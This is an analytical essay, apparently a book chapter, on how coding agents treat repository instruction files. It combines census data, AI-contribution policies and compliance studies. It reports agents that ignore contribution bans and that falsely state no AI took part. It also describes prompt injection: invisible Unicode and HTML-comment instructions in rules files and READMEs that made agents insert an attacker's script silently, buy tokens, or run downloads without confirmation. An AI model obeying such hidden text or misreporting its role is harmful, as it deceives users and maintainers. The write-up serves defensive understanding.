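Users often don't say what a change is for. A request to "fix the time-zone bug" could lead to a pull request or to a repair that never leaves the user's laptop. Running the tests and matching the surrounding code style are useful in either case, so the agent can do these first. Commit formats, credit lines and licence agreements matter only if the user wants to contribute the change, so they can wait until the user says so. When a rule would stop the work altogether, as the llama.cpp rule would, the agent should ask what the change is for.

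### Line B

In the running example, the user's purpose is clear, since they asked for a pull request. The contractor wouldn't add line B's "Powered by" credit to the user's other projects, because it doesn't help fix the time-zone bug and the maintainers will judge the pull request without looking at those projects. Adding it would also change files outside the repository, where the library's authors have no authority. The agent should therefore not add the credit, but it can mention the line in its report in case the user wants to credit the library.

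The user may already have to credit the authors, because many licences require people who distribute a library to keep its copyright notice. That duty comes from using the library and doesn't depend on AGENTS.md, so the agent should tell the user if it sees that one of their projects is missing a notice. A copyright notice is usually a few lines in a text file, far less prominent than a "Powered by" badge.

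A repository file might tell the agent to run the test suite and, on the next line, to credit the file's author. The request for credit gains no authority from appearing beside the test instruction. It also gives the agent little reason to doubt that instruction, because wanting credit is normal and is hardly evidence that the test suite is dangerous. If the second line instead told the agent to hide something from the user, the agent would have good reason to distrust the whole file and should also ask before running the tests.

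## What surveys of instruction files show about their authors

When an agent follows a project rule that comes without a reason, it relies on the rule's author knowing the project. That is sensible if the author is a maintainer who has dealt with the problem the rule prevents, but less so if the rule came from a template or if another agent wrote it after a quick look at the code. Several studies of large collections of instruction files give some idea of how often each of these happens.

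### The census of October 2026

Zarzycki's census of public GitHub repositories, taken on 16 October 2026, covers 22,854 projects. Each had at least 1,000 stars, had changed in the previous 90 days and was written mainly in one of thirteen programming languages. The census excludes forks and archived projects. Unlike many earlier studies, it did not start from projects already known to use agents, so it shows how common instruction files are among popular projects in general.

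Of these repositories, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder. The share was 23.2% among projects with fewer than 5,000 stars and 59.6% among the 89 with 100,000 or more. Someone who clones one of the most-starred projects will therefore probably get an instruction file with it.

CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md both exist in 2,388 repositories, but usually one only points to the other. CLAUDE.md points to AGENTS.md in 1,540 of them, and AGENTS.md points to CLAUDE.md in 182. Zarzycki followed these links and treated the contents of both files as one *instruction set*, so that no text counted twice. The median set has 818 words, and a tenth of the sets have more than 3,010.

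Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5 then split the files into 341,852 statements, each containing one claim or instruction. Haiku also coded the statements, for example as a rule or a description, and a second model, Sonnet 5.5, recoded a sample of 1,198 files. Most of the headline percentages come from the 992 repositories whose files Sonnet coded completely. Zarzycki had drawn the sample by file, so some repositories were more likely to be included than others, and therefore weighted each repository by the inverse of its chance of inclusion. Because the files contained instructions to agents, every prompt included an instruction to treat them as data.

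Nearly all instruction sets (98.2%) contain at least one rule. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions, and 17.6% are references such as commands and pointers to other documents. At least one rule concerns the code in 88.7% of projects, the workflow in 85.4%, and the agent's own behaviour in 79.3%. The most common specific subject, checking the work before declaring it done, appears in only about half of projects.

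Most directives (74.0%) come with no reason, although 82.9% of projects include a reason at least once. Only 10.8% of projects cite an incident or other evidence anywhere.

The files also rarely show whether a maintainer was writing for their own agent or for the agents of everyone who clones the project. Almost every directive addresses an unnamed agent. Only 8.6% of projects name a particular agent somewhere, and 8.3% address human contributors. A rule such as "keep answers short" belongs only in instructions for the maintainer's own agent.

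Rules on crediting AI differ between commit messages and pull request descriptions. Among the 1,739 files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit naming the AI and 3.5% require it. Among the 1,345 files with rules on pull request descriptions, 5.7% require contributors to disclose AI use and 1.9% prohibit it. These are mostly different projects, so the figures don't show that the same maintainers want disclosure in one place but not the other. Projects that prohibit disclosure remove one of the few signs of whether an agent wrote their instruction files.

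### Generated, inserted and copied text

Zarzycki searched the text and history of each instruction set for signs of its origin. An *AI-marked* commit is one whose message or author address names a coding agent.

| Sign of origin | Instruction sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text typical of a command that generates the file | 948 | 15.8% |
| Block that a framework or tool writes into the file | 93 | 1.6% |
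| Paragraph identical to one in the files of at least two other owners | 205 | 3.4% |
| AI-marked first commit | 1,054 | 17.7% |
| AI-marked later commit | 2,163 | 36.4% |
| Any later commit | 4,860 | 81.8% |

About a third of the sets (33.1%) carry a trace of a generator, a tool or shared text, or began with an AI-marked commit. One set can show several of these signs.

The generator traces come mostly from `/init`, Claude Code's command for generating a CLAUDE.md. The standard opening line it writes appears verbatim in 692 sets. The similar command in Codex leaves only a recognisable set of headings, and other tools leave no trace, so this row mainly measures the use of Claude Code. The share falls from 17.1% in the lowest tier of stars to 9.4% in the highest. A generated description of the code is probably harmless and may be accurate, but an agent that defers to it is relying on another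 model's reading of code it could read itself.

Of the 93 sets with inserted blocks, 44 contain a warning about outdated training data that the Next.js development server adds. Turborepo and Nx, which manage large codebases, insert similar blocks, as do Laravel Boost and the issue tracker beads. Because these programs run on a developer's machine, a user who starts one in a clone may find new text in AGENTS.md that neither they nor the maintainers wrote. If the user commits the file, the commit history will show the user's name. A malicious package could rewrite the file in the same way.

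About half of the sets with shared paragraphs also carry generator text or a tool's block. Of the other 104, 32 contain the same general guidelines on how coding agents should behave. Zarzycki can't say whether these projects copied from one another or from a common source. Either way, the guidelines aren't based on knowledge of the particular project, so an agent has less reason to follow them on trust than to follow an unexplained rule about one folder. The maintainer who pasted them in presumably agreed with them, which gives the agent some reason to follow them when its work is meant for that maintainer.

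Of the 106,279 commits that touched these files, 24.5% carry an AI mark. The true share of assisted commits is probably higher, because tools differ in whether they add a mark and some projects forbid it. Most of the marks come from Claude. A mark doesn't show which words the agent chose, because a maintainer may have dictated the rule and left the agent to save it.

Developers' accounts suggest that the signs in the table miss a lot. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 people who write rules files for editors such as Cursor. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 71.7% said they generate rules with AI and then refine them, 48.5% add a rule when the AI makes a mistake, 38.4% copy and adapt rules from other projects or templates, and 35.4% write them from scratch.

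The survey and the census cover different people, and fewer than 5% of the invited developers gave a usable answer. Even so, the gap between 71.7% and 33.1% is large, probably in part because generated text that someone has edited looks like any other text.

Cai and colleagues also collected 7,310 rules from 83 projects whose descriptions said their makers had used an AI editor. In 25 of these projects the editor was Amazon's Kiro, which automatically creates three instruction files. The study left out one, a product description, and kept the other two. So a collection of rules that developers supposedly wrote may include some that an editor first generated.

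### Several authors, one file

Suppose the date library's AGENTS.md began as a CLAUDE.md that a maintainer generated with `/init`. A second maintainer added the instruction to run the full test suite. An agent added three lines after a failed build, and somebody pasted in general guidelines from another project. A marketing-minded contributor proposed the "Powered by" credit, which a maintainer merged along with a larger change. Someone later renamed the file to AGENTS.md.

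This history is invented, but the census has examples of most of its steps. In 396 repositories that started with CLAUDE.md, that file later became a pointer to AGENTS.md, and 337 of those files had previously held content. Two-thirds of the conversions happened in the commit that created AGENTS.md, so the text typically moved in one step. The first commit of such an AGENTS.md shows who moved the text, and the people who wrote it appear only in the history of CLAUDE.md.

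An instruction file therefore often has several authors, some of them programs, and an agent has more reason to follow some than others. The maintainer who added the test command knows what breaks. The generator's lines reflect only what the code showed on one day, and the contributor who proposed the credit may have known the project well but was asking for something else. A merge gives all these lines the project's approval, but it doesn't show that whoever wrote a line had the knowledge that makes an unexplained rule worth following. The agent can sometimes check a rule itself, for instance by looking at whether the folder or command it mentions still exists.

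People treat books and laws as the work of whoever put their name to them, even though editors and drafters also work on them. It would be reasonable to treat an instruction file that maintainers have kept in their project for a year the same way, whoever typed it, if the maintainers regularly reviewed these files and removed what they didn't want.

### How the files grow

Most files change after their first commit. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 files from 1,925 agent-using repositories, and between 59% and 67% of the files had more than one commit, depending on the tool. In the census, 80.0% of AGENTS.md files and 67.7% of CLAUDE.md files did. The share was lower in two other samples. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, whose study Zarzycki cites, found that half of their AGENTS.md files had never changed, and only 117 of the 325 rules files that Cai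 and colleagues collected had changed. Many of the projects in the Cai sample were small and new, and half had a single contributor.

Changes to instruction files are mostly additions. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 commits to existing files and found new instructions in 66 and deletions in 19.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked individual instructions in 1,867 repositories from the same collection. A program split every version of each file into single instructions and matched them from one version to the next, which gave 247,694 instruction lifetimes. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled. Two-thirds of removals (67.2%) came in commits that deleted at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. The file usually started growing again afterward.

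Leaving those mass rewrites aside, Chakrabarti estimated the chance that someone deletes an instruction at the *a*-th commit to the file since it appeared, provided it has lasted that long:

*h*(*a*) = 0.072 × exp(−0.222*a*)

The chance that a commit removes an instruction is about 5.8% at the first commit and 0.8% at the tenth, and it halves roughly every three commits. If *h*(*a*) is that chance at commit *a*, the probability that the instruction survives a given number of commits is the product of 1 − *h*(*a*) over those commits. Because *h* shrinks so quickly, the product levels off at 74.5%. By this estimate, about three in four instructions would stay forever if nobody rewrote the whole file.

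Chakrabarti argues that people forget why a rule is there and then don't dare to remove it. This fits the findings that people delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people delete them, and that files with a recorded reason somewhere go through mass rewrites 33% less often. Chakrabarti searched for fixed phrases such as "because" or "so that" and found them in only 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki used models to classify each statement in context and found reasons for about a quarter of directives, so the two figures measure different things.

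Another possibility is that bad instructions are deleted early and good ones remain. Chakrabarti tested a version of this and found that it fitted the data much worse than the forgetting curve. In a second estimate in the appendix, though, it fitted nearly as well (0.54 against 0.66 on the same measure). Forgetting is plausible, but the data don't settle it. Researchers could test it on other file histories, such as those Cardoen, Mens and Decan assembled in *GHAgentFiles*.

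If forgetting explains even part of this, a line's continued presence in the file is weak evidence that today's maintainers want it. The same goes for a user who has kept a fork for years, since they may have left some lines alone because they no longer knew what removing them would do. An old rule that the user has seen and kept is still some evidence that they have adopted it, though weaker evidence than a rule they wrote last month.

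### Different samples, different files

The surveys disagree on some numbers, mostly because they covered different projects. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found instruction files in 5% of mature repositories. Díaz and colleagues, also cited by the census, found them in 21.7% of repositories that use agents. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found a median file length of 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for GitHub Copilot and 335.5 for Codex, well below the median of 818 in Zarzycki's census. Their 2025 study included repositories with as few as five stars, and it measured single files, while the census measured whole instruction sets.

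The largest difference in content is in text about the agent itself, such as its role and how it should behave. Human coders found such text in 22% of the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files from the 2025 study. Zarzycki used a model to apply the same categories, corrected for its tendency to assign too many, and got 71%, with a wide interval of 59% to 92%. Maintainers may have learned over the year to write more about conduct, or popular projects may write more about it. Zarzycki warns that the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

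Santos, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents*, sorted 328 CLAUDE.md files from 100 popular projects by their section headings and found software architecture in 72.6% of them. Headings are a quick guide to what a file is mostly about, but they would not reveal a "Powered by" instruction in a section called "Development guidelines".

In the census, Zarzycki counted Cursor rules files, where line D of the running example appears, but did not analyze their content. The current format appeared in 1.5% of the repositories.

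### Reading, obeying and coding

None of these counts shows that anyone read the files. A commit shows only that a person or program saved a change. The studies provide even less evidence about users who clone the projects, because cloning leaves no record of which files they open.

The surveys also can't show whether agents obeyed the files. To find that out, researchers have to compare each file with what agents did while it was in force. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) matches 10,763 agent commits in 307 repositories to the version of the instructions available at the time. Controlled studies disagree on whether the files help agents do better work.

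Some of the census's figures are also more reliable than others. Those for adoption, length and file history are plain counts, but the percentages about content depend on how models coded the text, and the human check on that coding was small. Zarzycki, the only reviewer, drew 100 statements but coded only 60 because the work took longer than planned. The models had split the text in the right places 92% of the time. Excluding references, reviewer and models agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82–83% of cases. They agreed on its broad subject in only 43–50%, and on its specific subject in 32–37%.

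The models agreed with each other much more often than with the reviewer, so their agreement is weak evidence that their codes are right. The reviewer also tended to code a list of commands as a rule where the models coded it as a reference, which suggests that a human count would put the share of rules above 52.6%. No human checked the 74.0% figure in the blind coding, which did not cover whether a directive gives a reason, but a moderate error would still leave most directives unexplained. The 3.5% and 7.4% figures for AI credit are less reliable because they come from Haiku's uncorrected codes.

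The census also doesn't count author-serving directives, so it can't show how common line B is. Because it covers only well-known, active projects, it provides little evidence about the repositories that should worry users most, such as one that an unknown recruiter sent them.

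## Project rules on AI-generated contributions

Most rules in an instruction file concern how an agent should work, but line C of the running example concerns whether it should contribute at all. Line C is the rule in CONTRIBUTING.md that the maintainers refuse AI-generated pull requests. The user has asked for a pull request, so the agent can't follow both the request and the rule. Asking what a contractor who only wanted to do the job well would do doesn't help, because the rule forbids the job.

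Maintainers write such rules largely because an agent can produce a change much faster than a person can review it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studies 67 prominent projects and communities with rules on AI. It quotes a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, who said that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". It also describes a dispute in Node.js, a program for running JavaScript, where more than 80 developers petitioned the project to ban AI-assisted contributions after a member of its steering committee submitted a 19,000-line change generated with Claude Code. Other projects refuse AI-written code because they can't tell where it came from or under what licence.

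### The kinds of rule

In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub for rules on contributors' use of AI. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations and sorted all 281 by hand. Two of them separately coded a sample of 30 and agreed on 90% of the codes.

| Rule | Share of policies | Example |
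|---|---|---|
| No AI in code contributions | 14.9% | Zig, a programming language |
| No AI in comments and discussions | 27.8% | DuckDB, a database |
| Contributors must disclose AI use | 48.8% | Deno, another program for running JavaScript |
| Contributors are responsible for what they submit | 43.4% | Mastodon, a social network |
| A person must understand, review or test the work | 67.3% | Rust Analyzer, a programming tool |

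The bans vary in scope. Zig refuses any text from a large language model (LLM), "whether it be code or prose", and the video downloader yt-dlp forbids AI for every kind of contribution. The ban in CodeMirror 5, a text editor component, covers code that AI wrote "either partially or fully", so a user who tidied up the agent's patch would still violate the ban. Projects ban AI from conversation nearly twice as often as from code, and some that welcome AI-written code still want a person to answer the reviewers.

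Projects that require disclosure differ on where and how contributors should make it. Deno requires it in the pull request description. Kafka, a data-streaming system, requires it in a *trailer*, a labelled line at the end of the commit message. The maintainers of the Linux kernel recently stopped requiring contributors to name the model, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies". RustPython requires a trailer that begins "Assisted-by" and forbids "Co-authored-by", which many coding agents use. An agent that credits itself with "Co-authored-by" would therefore break RustPython's rule even though it disclosed its involvement.

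Rules on human responsibility usually let contributors use any tool but require them to answer for the result. Ghostty, a terminal program, tells people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI's help. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), which compares the policies of six major organisations, counts the "answerability standard" of the compiler project LLVM among the rules that go further than regulators require.

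Some projects also limit who may submit. Hora and colleagues found 26 bans on agents that work without human supervision, such as the open-source OpenClaw. Nine policies restrict new or outside contributors. Mypy, a checking tool for Python code, closes pull requests from newcomers if they are mostly AI-written. PocketBase, a small database server, temporarily accepts pull requests only from existing collaborators because of AI-generated spam.

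### How common the rules are

Most repositories don't have one of these policies. Hora and colleagues found them in 245 of the 2,000, or about 12%. Only 42 of the full set of 281 policies ban AI from code contributions, so the search found bans in at most about 2% of the 2,000 repositories. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers looked at agent instruction files only if they contained the word "policy", and a maintainer can forbid AI contributions without using that word.

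*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, lists 72 formal policies among some 86 organisations. That is a much higher share, but RedMonk surveyed major organisations, which are more likely to have written policies on any subject. RedMonk also observes that complete bans cluster around low-level system projects, where reviewers have the least time. This fits the explanation based on review effort.

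Hora and colleagues also summarise a study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich of 385 AI policies, which grouped the rules under transparency, responsibility, attribution, constraints and enforcement. That study too found that projects mostly regulate AI-assisted work rather than prohibit it. Disclosure increased and exchanges in review became richer after projects adopted a policy.

It is less clear whether projects are becoming more permissive. The earlier *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) covered 118 policies and found that 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, compared with 83.3% in the later and larger study. But the other 22% in the earlier study were policies that "discouraged" AI, including Mastodon's statement that it generally doesn't encourage AI-assisted contributions, while the later study counted only policies that forbid it. The increase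 could therefore come from the change in categories.

### Why the rule binds without the user's consent

Line A has authority because following it serves the work the user asked for. Line C has no such support, since the user asked for the opposite and may think the rule is silly. It still limits what the agent may do, because a pull request appears in the maintainers' project and one of them has to spend time reading it or at least closing it. The maintainers can decide on what terms they will do that.

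Users can't waive a project's rules on AI-generated contributions. They can let an agent do anything they are entitled to do themselves, such as changing every file in their own clone. But they aren't entitled to submit AI-written work to maintainers who have refused it, so they can't authorize an agent to do so, even if they have never read the project's rules.

Often the agent doesn't need this argument, because the user wouldn't want to send a pull request that the maintainers will probably close. The maintainers' right matters when the user wants to send it anyway and hopes nobody will notice.

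If a project has no rule on AI, an agent can reasonably take the ability to open a pull request as an invitation. It can't do so once it has read a refusal, because the hosting site lets anyone with an account open a pull request and doesn't check whether the project allows it. An open-source licence usually allows anyone to change the code with whatever tools they like, but it doesn't oblige the maintainers to look at the result.

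Some of these rules will also shut out people with good reasons to use AI. A contributor who writes poor English may need it to translate their comments, and Directus, a content management system, explicitly allows this. A project that bans AI from all discussion would exclude that contributor, perhaps unintentionally. The contributor can ask the maintainers for an exception, but the agent can't grant one.

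### What the rule doesn't reach

Maintainers have the right to keep things out of their project, but not to direct what happens anywhere else. The argument for line C therefore doesn't support line B, the "Powered by" credit.

The contributing guide for llama.cpp tells any agent working without human oversight not to contribute, to stop, and to "UPDATE your memory or configuration" so that llama.cpp is no longer on its list of places to contribute. The agent should stop, because the maintainers are entitled to refuse its work. But its memory belongs to the user and affects later sessions on other projects, so it shouldn't edit that memory on the maintainers' instruction. Although this edit would do little harm, an agent that followed any repository's instructions to edit its memory would also follow a hostile repository's. The agent could suggest the edit to the user instead.

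Because a ban can only make the agent refuse, the agent also doesn't need to be sure who wrote it. If an outsider planted a false ban, the agent would hold back a pull request and tell the user why, and the user could check with the maintainers. The harm *c* in the decision rule above would be a short delay, so the agent can obey a ban even on modest evidence that it is genuine.

A ban on AI contributions doesn't apply to a user's private fork, because nothing enters the maintainers' project. llama.cpp explicitly exempts private forks, but the same holds for projects that don't mention them. The agent can fix the time-zone bug in the user's clone even if CONTRIBUTING.md bans AI contributions. The ban applies when the user or the agent submits the change as a pull request or, in some projects, posts an AI-written issue.

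As with credit lines, the agent should follow the rules of the project receiving the change, but the clone may hold an out-of-date copy of them. Hora and colleagues followed 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy and found that contributors had created 84 in 2026 and that projects had already revised half. NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, removed its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for agents to AGENTS.md. The agent should check the policy on the project's base branch before telling the user that the project refuses AI work.

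### What the agent owes the user and the project

The agent should warn the user early if a project's rules prohibit AI-generated contributions. If the request includes a pull request, the agent can check for a contribution policy before it starts, which takes a few seconds and may save the user from waiting for work they can't submit. If it finds the rule late, it should tell the user at once.

The user also bears the consequences. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions in the policies they read. Of these, 91 were closing pull requests with little or no review, and 39 were blocking the contributor. Ghostty puts people who submit obviously bad AI work on a public list, which other projects may also use. The list would name the user, even if only the agent had read the rule.

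Even if a project allows AI, the agent should normally stop before submitting. Two-thirds of the policies require a person to understand, review or test the change, and an agent that opens the pull request itself takes away the user's chance to do that first. It can instead prepare the commits, explain them, list the tests it ran, and let the user review and submit the work. The maintainers of DSPy, a framework for programming with language models, similarly tell agents not to open pull requests and to "Instruct your user to submit the contribution themselves". If the user has read the change and wants the agent to submit it, the agent can do so in projects that allow this.

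The agent owes the project honesty about its own part in a contribution. The maintainers aren't its principals, but it still may not lie to them, just as a contractor working for a client may not lie to the building's manager. The agent shouldn't tick a box stating that no AI was involved, or certify on the user's behalf that the user has understood the code. If the user asks it to remove every sign of AI from a pull request to a project that requires disclosure, it should refuse.

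An agent can leave out a credit line without deceiving anyone when the project's rules require it. Requests, a popular Python library, accepts work done with LLM tools but requires contributors to "remove any LLM co-author tags" and take ownership of every line. The maintainers know that some of the work they receive will be AI-assisted and have chosen not to have it marked.

Some maintainers have addressed a disclosure rule to the agent itself. Hora and Robbes found one in the contributing guide of Terraform, a tool for setting up servers. The rule is that LLM agents and people using them should put a marker in the pull request title "for expedited processing". The phrase could mean a quicker review or a quicker refusal. Either way, the agent should add the marker, because it is true and affects only the pull request. It should tell the user first, since the marker may change how the maintainers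 treat the work.

A marker in the title detects only agents that read the contributing guide and are honest. An agent that ignores the guide would pass for a human contributor, so a title without a marker doesn't show that the contributor is human.

### Whether agents comply

Agents seldom read these guides. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, collected 455 rules from 102 open-source communities and built a test from 106 real issues in 49 repositories. Each issue tested compliance with one rule, which might ban AI contributions, require disclosure, require certain checks before submission, or reserve a step for a human. The agents worked in a copy of the repository from before the fix and had to deliver commits and a pull request description, as a contributor would.

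The agents were Codex with two different models, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without help, they opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding cases where the harness had loaded the rule automatically. Yang and colleagues then tried quoting the rule word for word in AGENTS.md. Separately, they sent the agent one message after it had finished, naming the clause it had broken and asking it to correct the submission. The table gives the range across the four agents. The last column includes runs that had complied from the start.

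| Rule | No help | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |
| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |

No agent refused banned work without help. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, refused in 3 of 30 runs when given the rule, and it kept its contribution in all 30 after the correction. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that add a step to their work but resist instructions to undo that work. They suspect that training never rewards a model for stopping.

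Another possible explanation is that the agents put the user's request above text in the repository, as they are instructed to in most harnesses. That could explain the results when AGENTS.md contained the ban, but not why some agents kept the work after being asked outright in a message to withdraw it.

Yang and colleagues' measure for bans is stricter than the standard proposed here. They counted the commits and written description as a submission, although nothing left the test environment, and an agent complied only if it said it was declining because of the policy. An agent that fixed the bug in the clone and warned the user not to send it might have failed. The strict measure alone can't explain the results, because in 242 of the 248 runs that broke a rule of any kind, the agent had never opened the policy and so had nothing to warn about. The samples are also small, with about 30 runs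 per agent for each rule and only 9 or 10 for steps reserved for humans. Zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%.

Some of the agents that disclosed AI use also made false statements. In some runs, DeepSeek and the older Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex, signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked boxes stating that no AI had taken part. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harness should fill in the model's name, since it has that information. That would remove the errors about the vendor, but it would not stop agents from falsely stating that no AI had taken part.

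Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, tested a much wider range of project rules, most of them on documentation, code style and tests. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 projects into 823 rules that a program can check, 37 of them on AI assistance, and gave agents 500 bug-fixing tasks. The agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Truong and colleagues told the agents where to find the rules and to look there before starting, but the agents searched for them in only 28.9% of runs. Putting all the rules in one local file raised compliance by less than nine percentage points on average.

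An agent can learn little about one project's rules from another project's contributing guide. Among web frameworks, for example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages and Flask prohibits it.

Users therefore can't count on an agent to notice a ban, and a general reminder in AGENTS.md hardly helped in the tests. Anyone who wants to contribute using an agent should read the policy themselves. Yang and colleagues advise projects serious about a ban to enforce it outside the agent, for example with a bot that closes AI-written pull requests.

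### Line C

The maintainers wrote line C for human contributors, but it also applies to the agent, which would be acting for one. The agent can still fix the time-zone bug in the clone, and the user can run the repaired library. But the rule bars the agent from opening the pull request, even though the user asked for one and never adopted the rule.

The agent should finish or keep the fix, not open the pull request, and tell the user which rule it found and in which file. It should also mention that the user can still use the fix privately, report the bug in their own words if the project accepts reports of bugs found with AI, or write a fix themselves. If they have already studied the agent's patch, they should ask the maintainers whether a fix they write would still count as their own work.

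Suppose the user replies, "Send it anyway, and don't mention that you wrote it." The agent should decline to send the patch or to write a description that hides its part in it. The patch is in the user's own folder, and the agent has no right to delete it or keep it from them. If the user then submits it under their own name, they are knowingly breaking the project's rule.

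## Cases of hidden text in rules files

Anyone who opened the surveyed files could read the text that the researchers counted, but a user could read the entire Cursor rules file that contains line D of the running example without finding that line.

### How a file can contain text that nobody sees

Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters computers use to store text, includes some invisible characters. *Zero-width* characters take up no space and can, for example, control whether neighbouring letters join. *Direction-changing* characters switch between left-to-right and right-to-left text in documents that mix languages such as English and Arabic. A few other invisible characters can stand in for ordinary letters. A language model receives the stored characters, so it can receive a sentence that people can't see on the screen.

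Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the program displaying it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and formatting characters had no visible effect when displayed in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Other programs may show some of these 130.

Most instruction files are written in Markdown, which allows a simpler way to hide text. Authors can put the text between special markers as an *HTML comment*, which a hosting site leaves out when it renders the file as a formatted page. Anyone who opens the raw file in a text editor will still see the comment.

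To detect hidden text, *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with a cleaned copy and raising an alert if the copy is missing characters. A person can also look for hidden text with an editor that marks invisible characters, or with a hex editor, which shows the stored bytes.

A version of this problem existed before coding agents. Boucher and Anderson (2023), in *Trojan Source*, showed that direction-changing characters can make source code appear in a different order from the one the compiler processes, so a reviewer could approve code that looks correct but does something else. The problem affected most compilers, editors and repositories. On the companion website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, they advise editors and hosting sites to mark such characters or warn about them.

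### The Rules File Backdoor

The hidden text in a rules file can be plain-English instructions to the model. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 18 March 2025) describes such an attack. Researchers at Karliner's company, Pillar Security, wrote a Cursor rules file that looked like harmless advice about web pages but also contained instructions in invisible characters. When they asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, it produced one that loaded a script from a site under the attacker's control, and the agent's reply did not mention the script.

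The hidden text presented the script as a security requirement and included an instruction not to mention it. According to SC World, GitHub Copilot also added the script without mentioning it.

Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to this position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. In this demonstration, a user who read the new page's code could have spotted the script, but still wouldn't have known why it was there, and the next page would probably have contained it again. Reviewing suggestions also doesn't protect against commands that an agent runs before anyone looks.

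On 1 May 2025, GitHub announced that its website now shows a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. It advised people to open such a file in an editor that shows the characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that they are necessary. The warning helps maintainers and anyone else who reads the file on the site, but a user who clones the project from the command line and starts an agent doesn't see it.

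Karliner adds that the malicious instructions often survive forking. A fork's owner can therefore pass on a line they have never seen. If the original project removes the line, the fork keeps it until its owner merges the fix. Public collections of rules files can also spread such instructions. At the time of the research, hidden characters were invisible in the pull request reviews through which these collections accept new rules.

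### How often it happens

Pillar's demonstration shows that invisible text in a rules file could steer two widely used assistants in early 2025, but Karliner gives no success rate and reports no real victims. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants*, nevertheless classifies the disclosure as an incident with "direct and realized" harm.

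The best evidence on how common hidden instructions are comes from Nakibly and Babo (2026), *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* They scanned the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub and decoded every stretch of invisible Unicode by hand. They found these characters in 1,777 READMEs, nearly always for legitimate reasons. Only one README used them to instruct an agent reading it. The hidden text instructed AI models to praise every commit by a particular contributor, address the repository's author by an honorific title, and keep these instructions confidential.

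Hidden comments were much more common. Of the 107 repositories whose READMEs contained hidden text for AI agents, 105 used comments. The text steered what agents write in 80 of the 107, restricted agents in 23, and was an attack in only 4. The 4 attacks used only two different texts. One, added by the project's own lead developer, instructed visiting agents to buy tokens. The other instructed coding agents to run a long download and training procedure without asking the user to confirm.

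Nakibly and Babo also found a hidden equivalent of line B in a pull request to the project screenpipe. It was a comment instructing any AI agent to put a promotional header on every source file it created or edited, including files in other projects.

Their count leaves out agent instruction files, so it gives no rate for line D, and neither does Zarzycki's census. The rate could be higher than in READMEs, since many agents load rules files automatically and treat them as instructions. An agent that has already found a hidden sentence needs to know what such sentences are usually for. None of the readable messages in the READMEs was an ordinary project convention. Apart from the request for praise, they were demonstrations of attacks and of hidden writing, and copies of one well-known *jailbreak*, a text meant to make a model ignore its rules.

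### Why a user can't adopt hidden text

The argument that cloning implies acceptance relied on the user being able to read AGENTS.md quickly. A user who skips a file they could have read takes a chance on what it says, so it may be fair to assume they accept its ordinary contents. But a user who read the file would not have seen line D. A user's conduct can't imply acceptance of text they could not have read with their usual tools.

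A user who tells an agent to "follow the project's Cursor rules" doesn't authorize hidden text in them either, because they mean the rules they would find if they looked. People who sign a contract without reading it accept the printed clauses, but not one in invisible ink. When an agent asks permission to run a command, the user's approval also covers only the command they saw. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that direction-changing characters can lead a person to approve a command other than the one on the screen.

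Few people would decode line D, although a determined user could find it with a hex editor and Visual Studio Code would highlight it. The highlight shows only that something is there. Once someone has decoded the line and shown it to the user, the user can accept it like any other text, but the user has then adopted it from that moment, not from when they cloned the repository.

Comments are less clear-cut, because a user who opens the cloned file in an editor can read them. Maintainers also use them for innocent reasons, such as to leave a reminder to sort a list alphabetically without showing it on the formatted page. If the user's task involves that list, the agent can follow the reminder like any other project convention, whether or not the user saw the comment. But the agent shouldn't assume the user has accepted an instruction in a comment to do something the request doesn't call for,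 because the user may have read only the formatted page.

### Visible text that nobody reads

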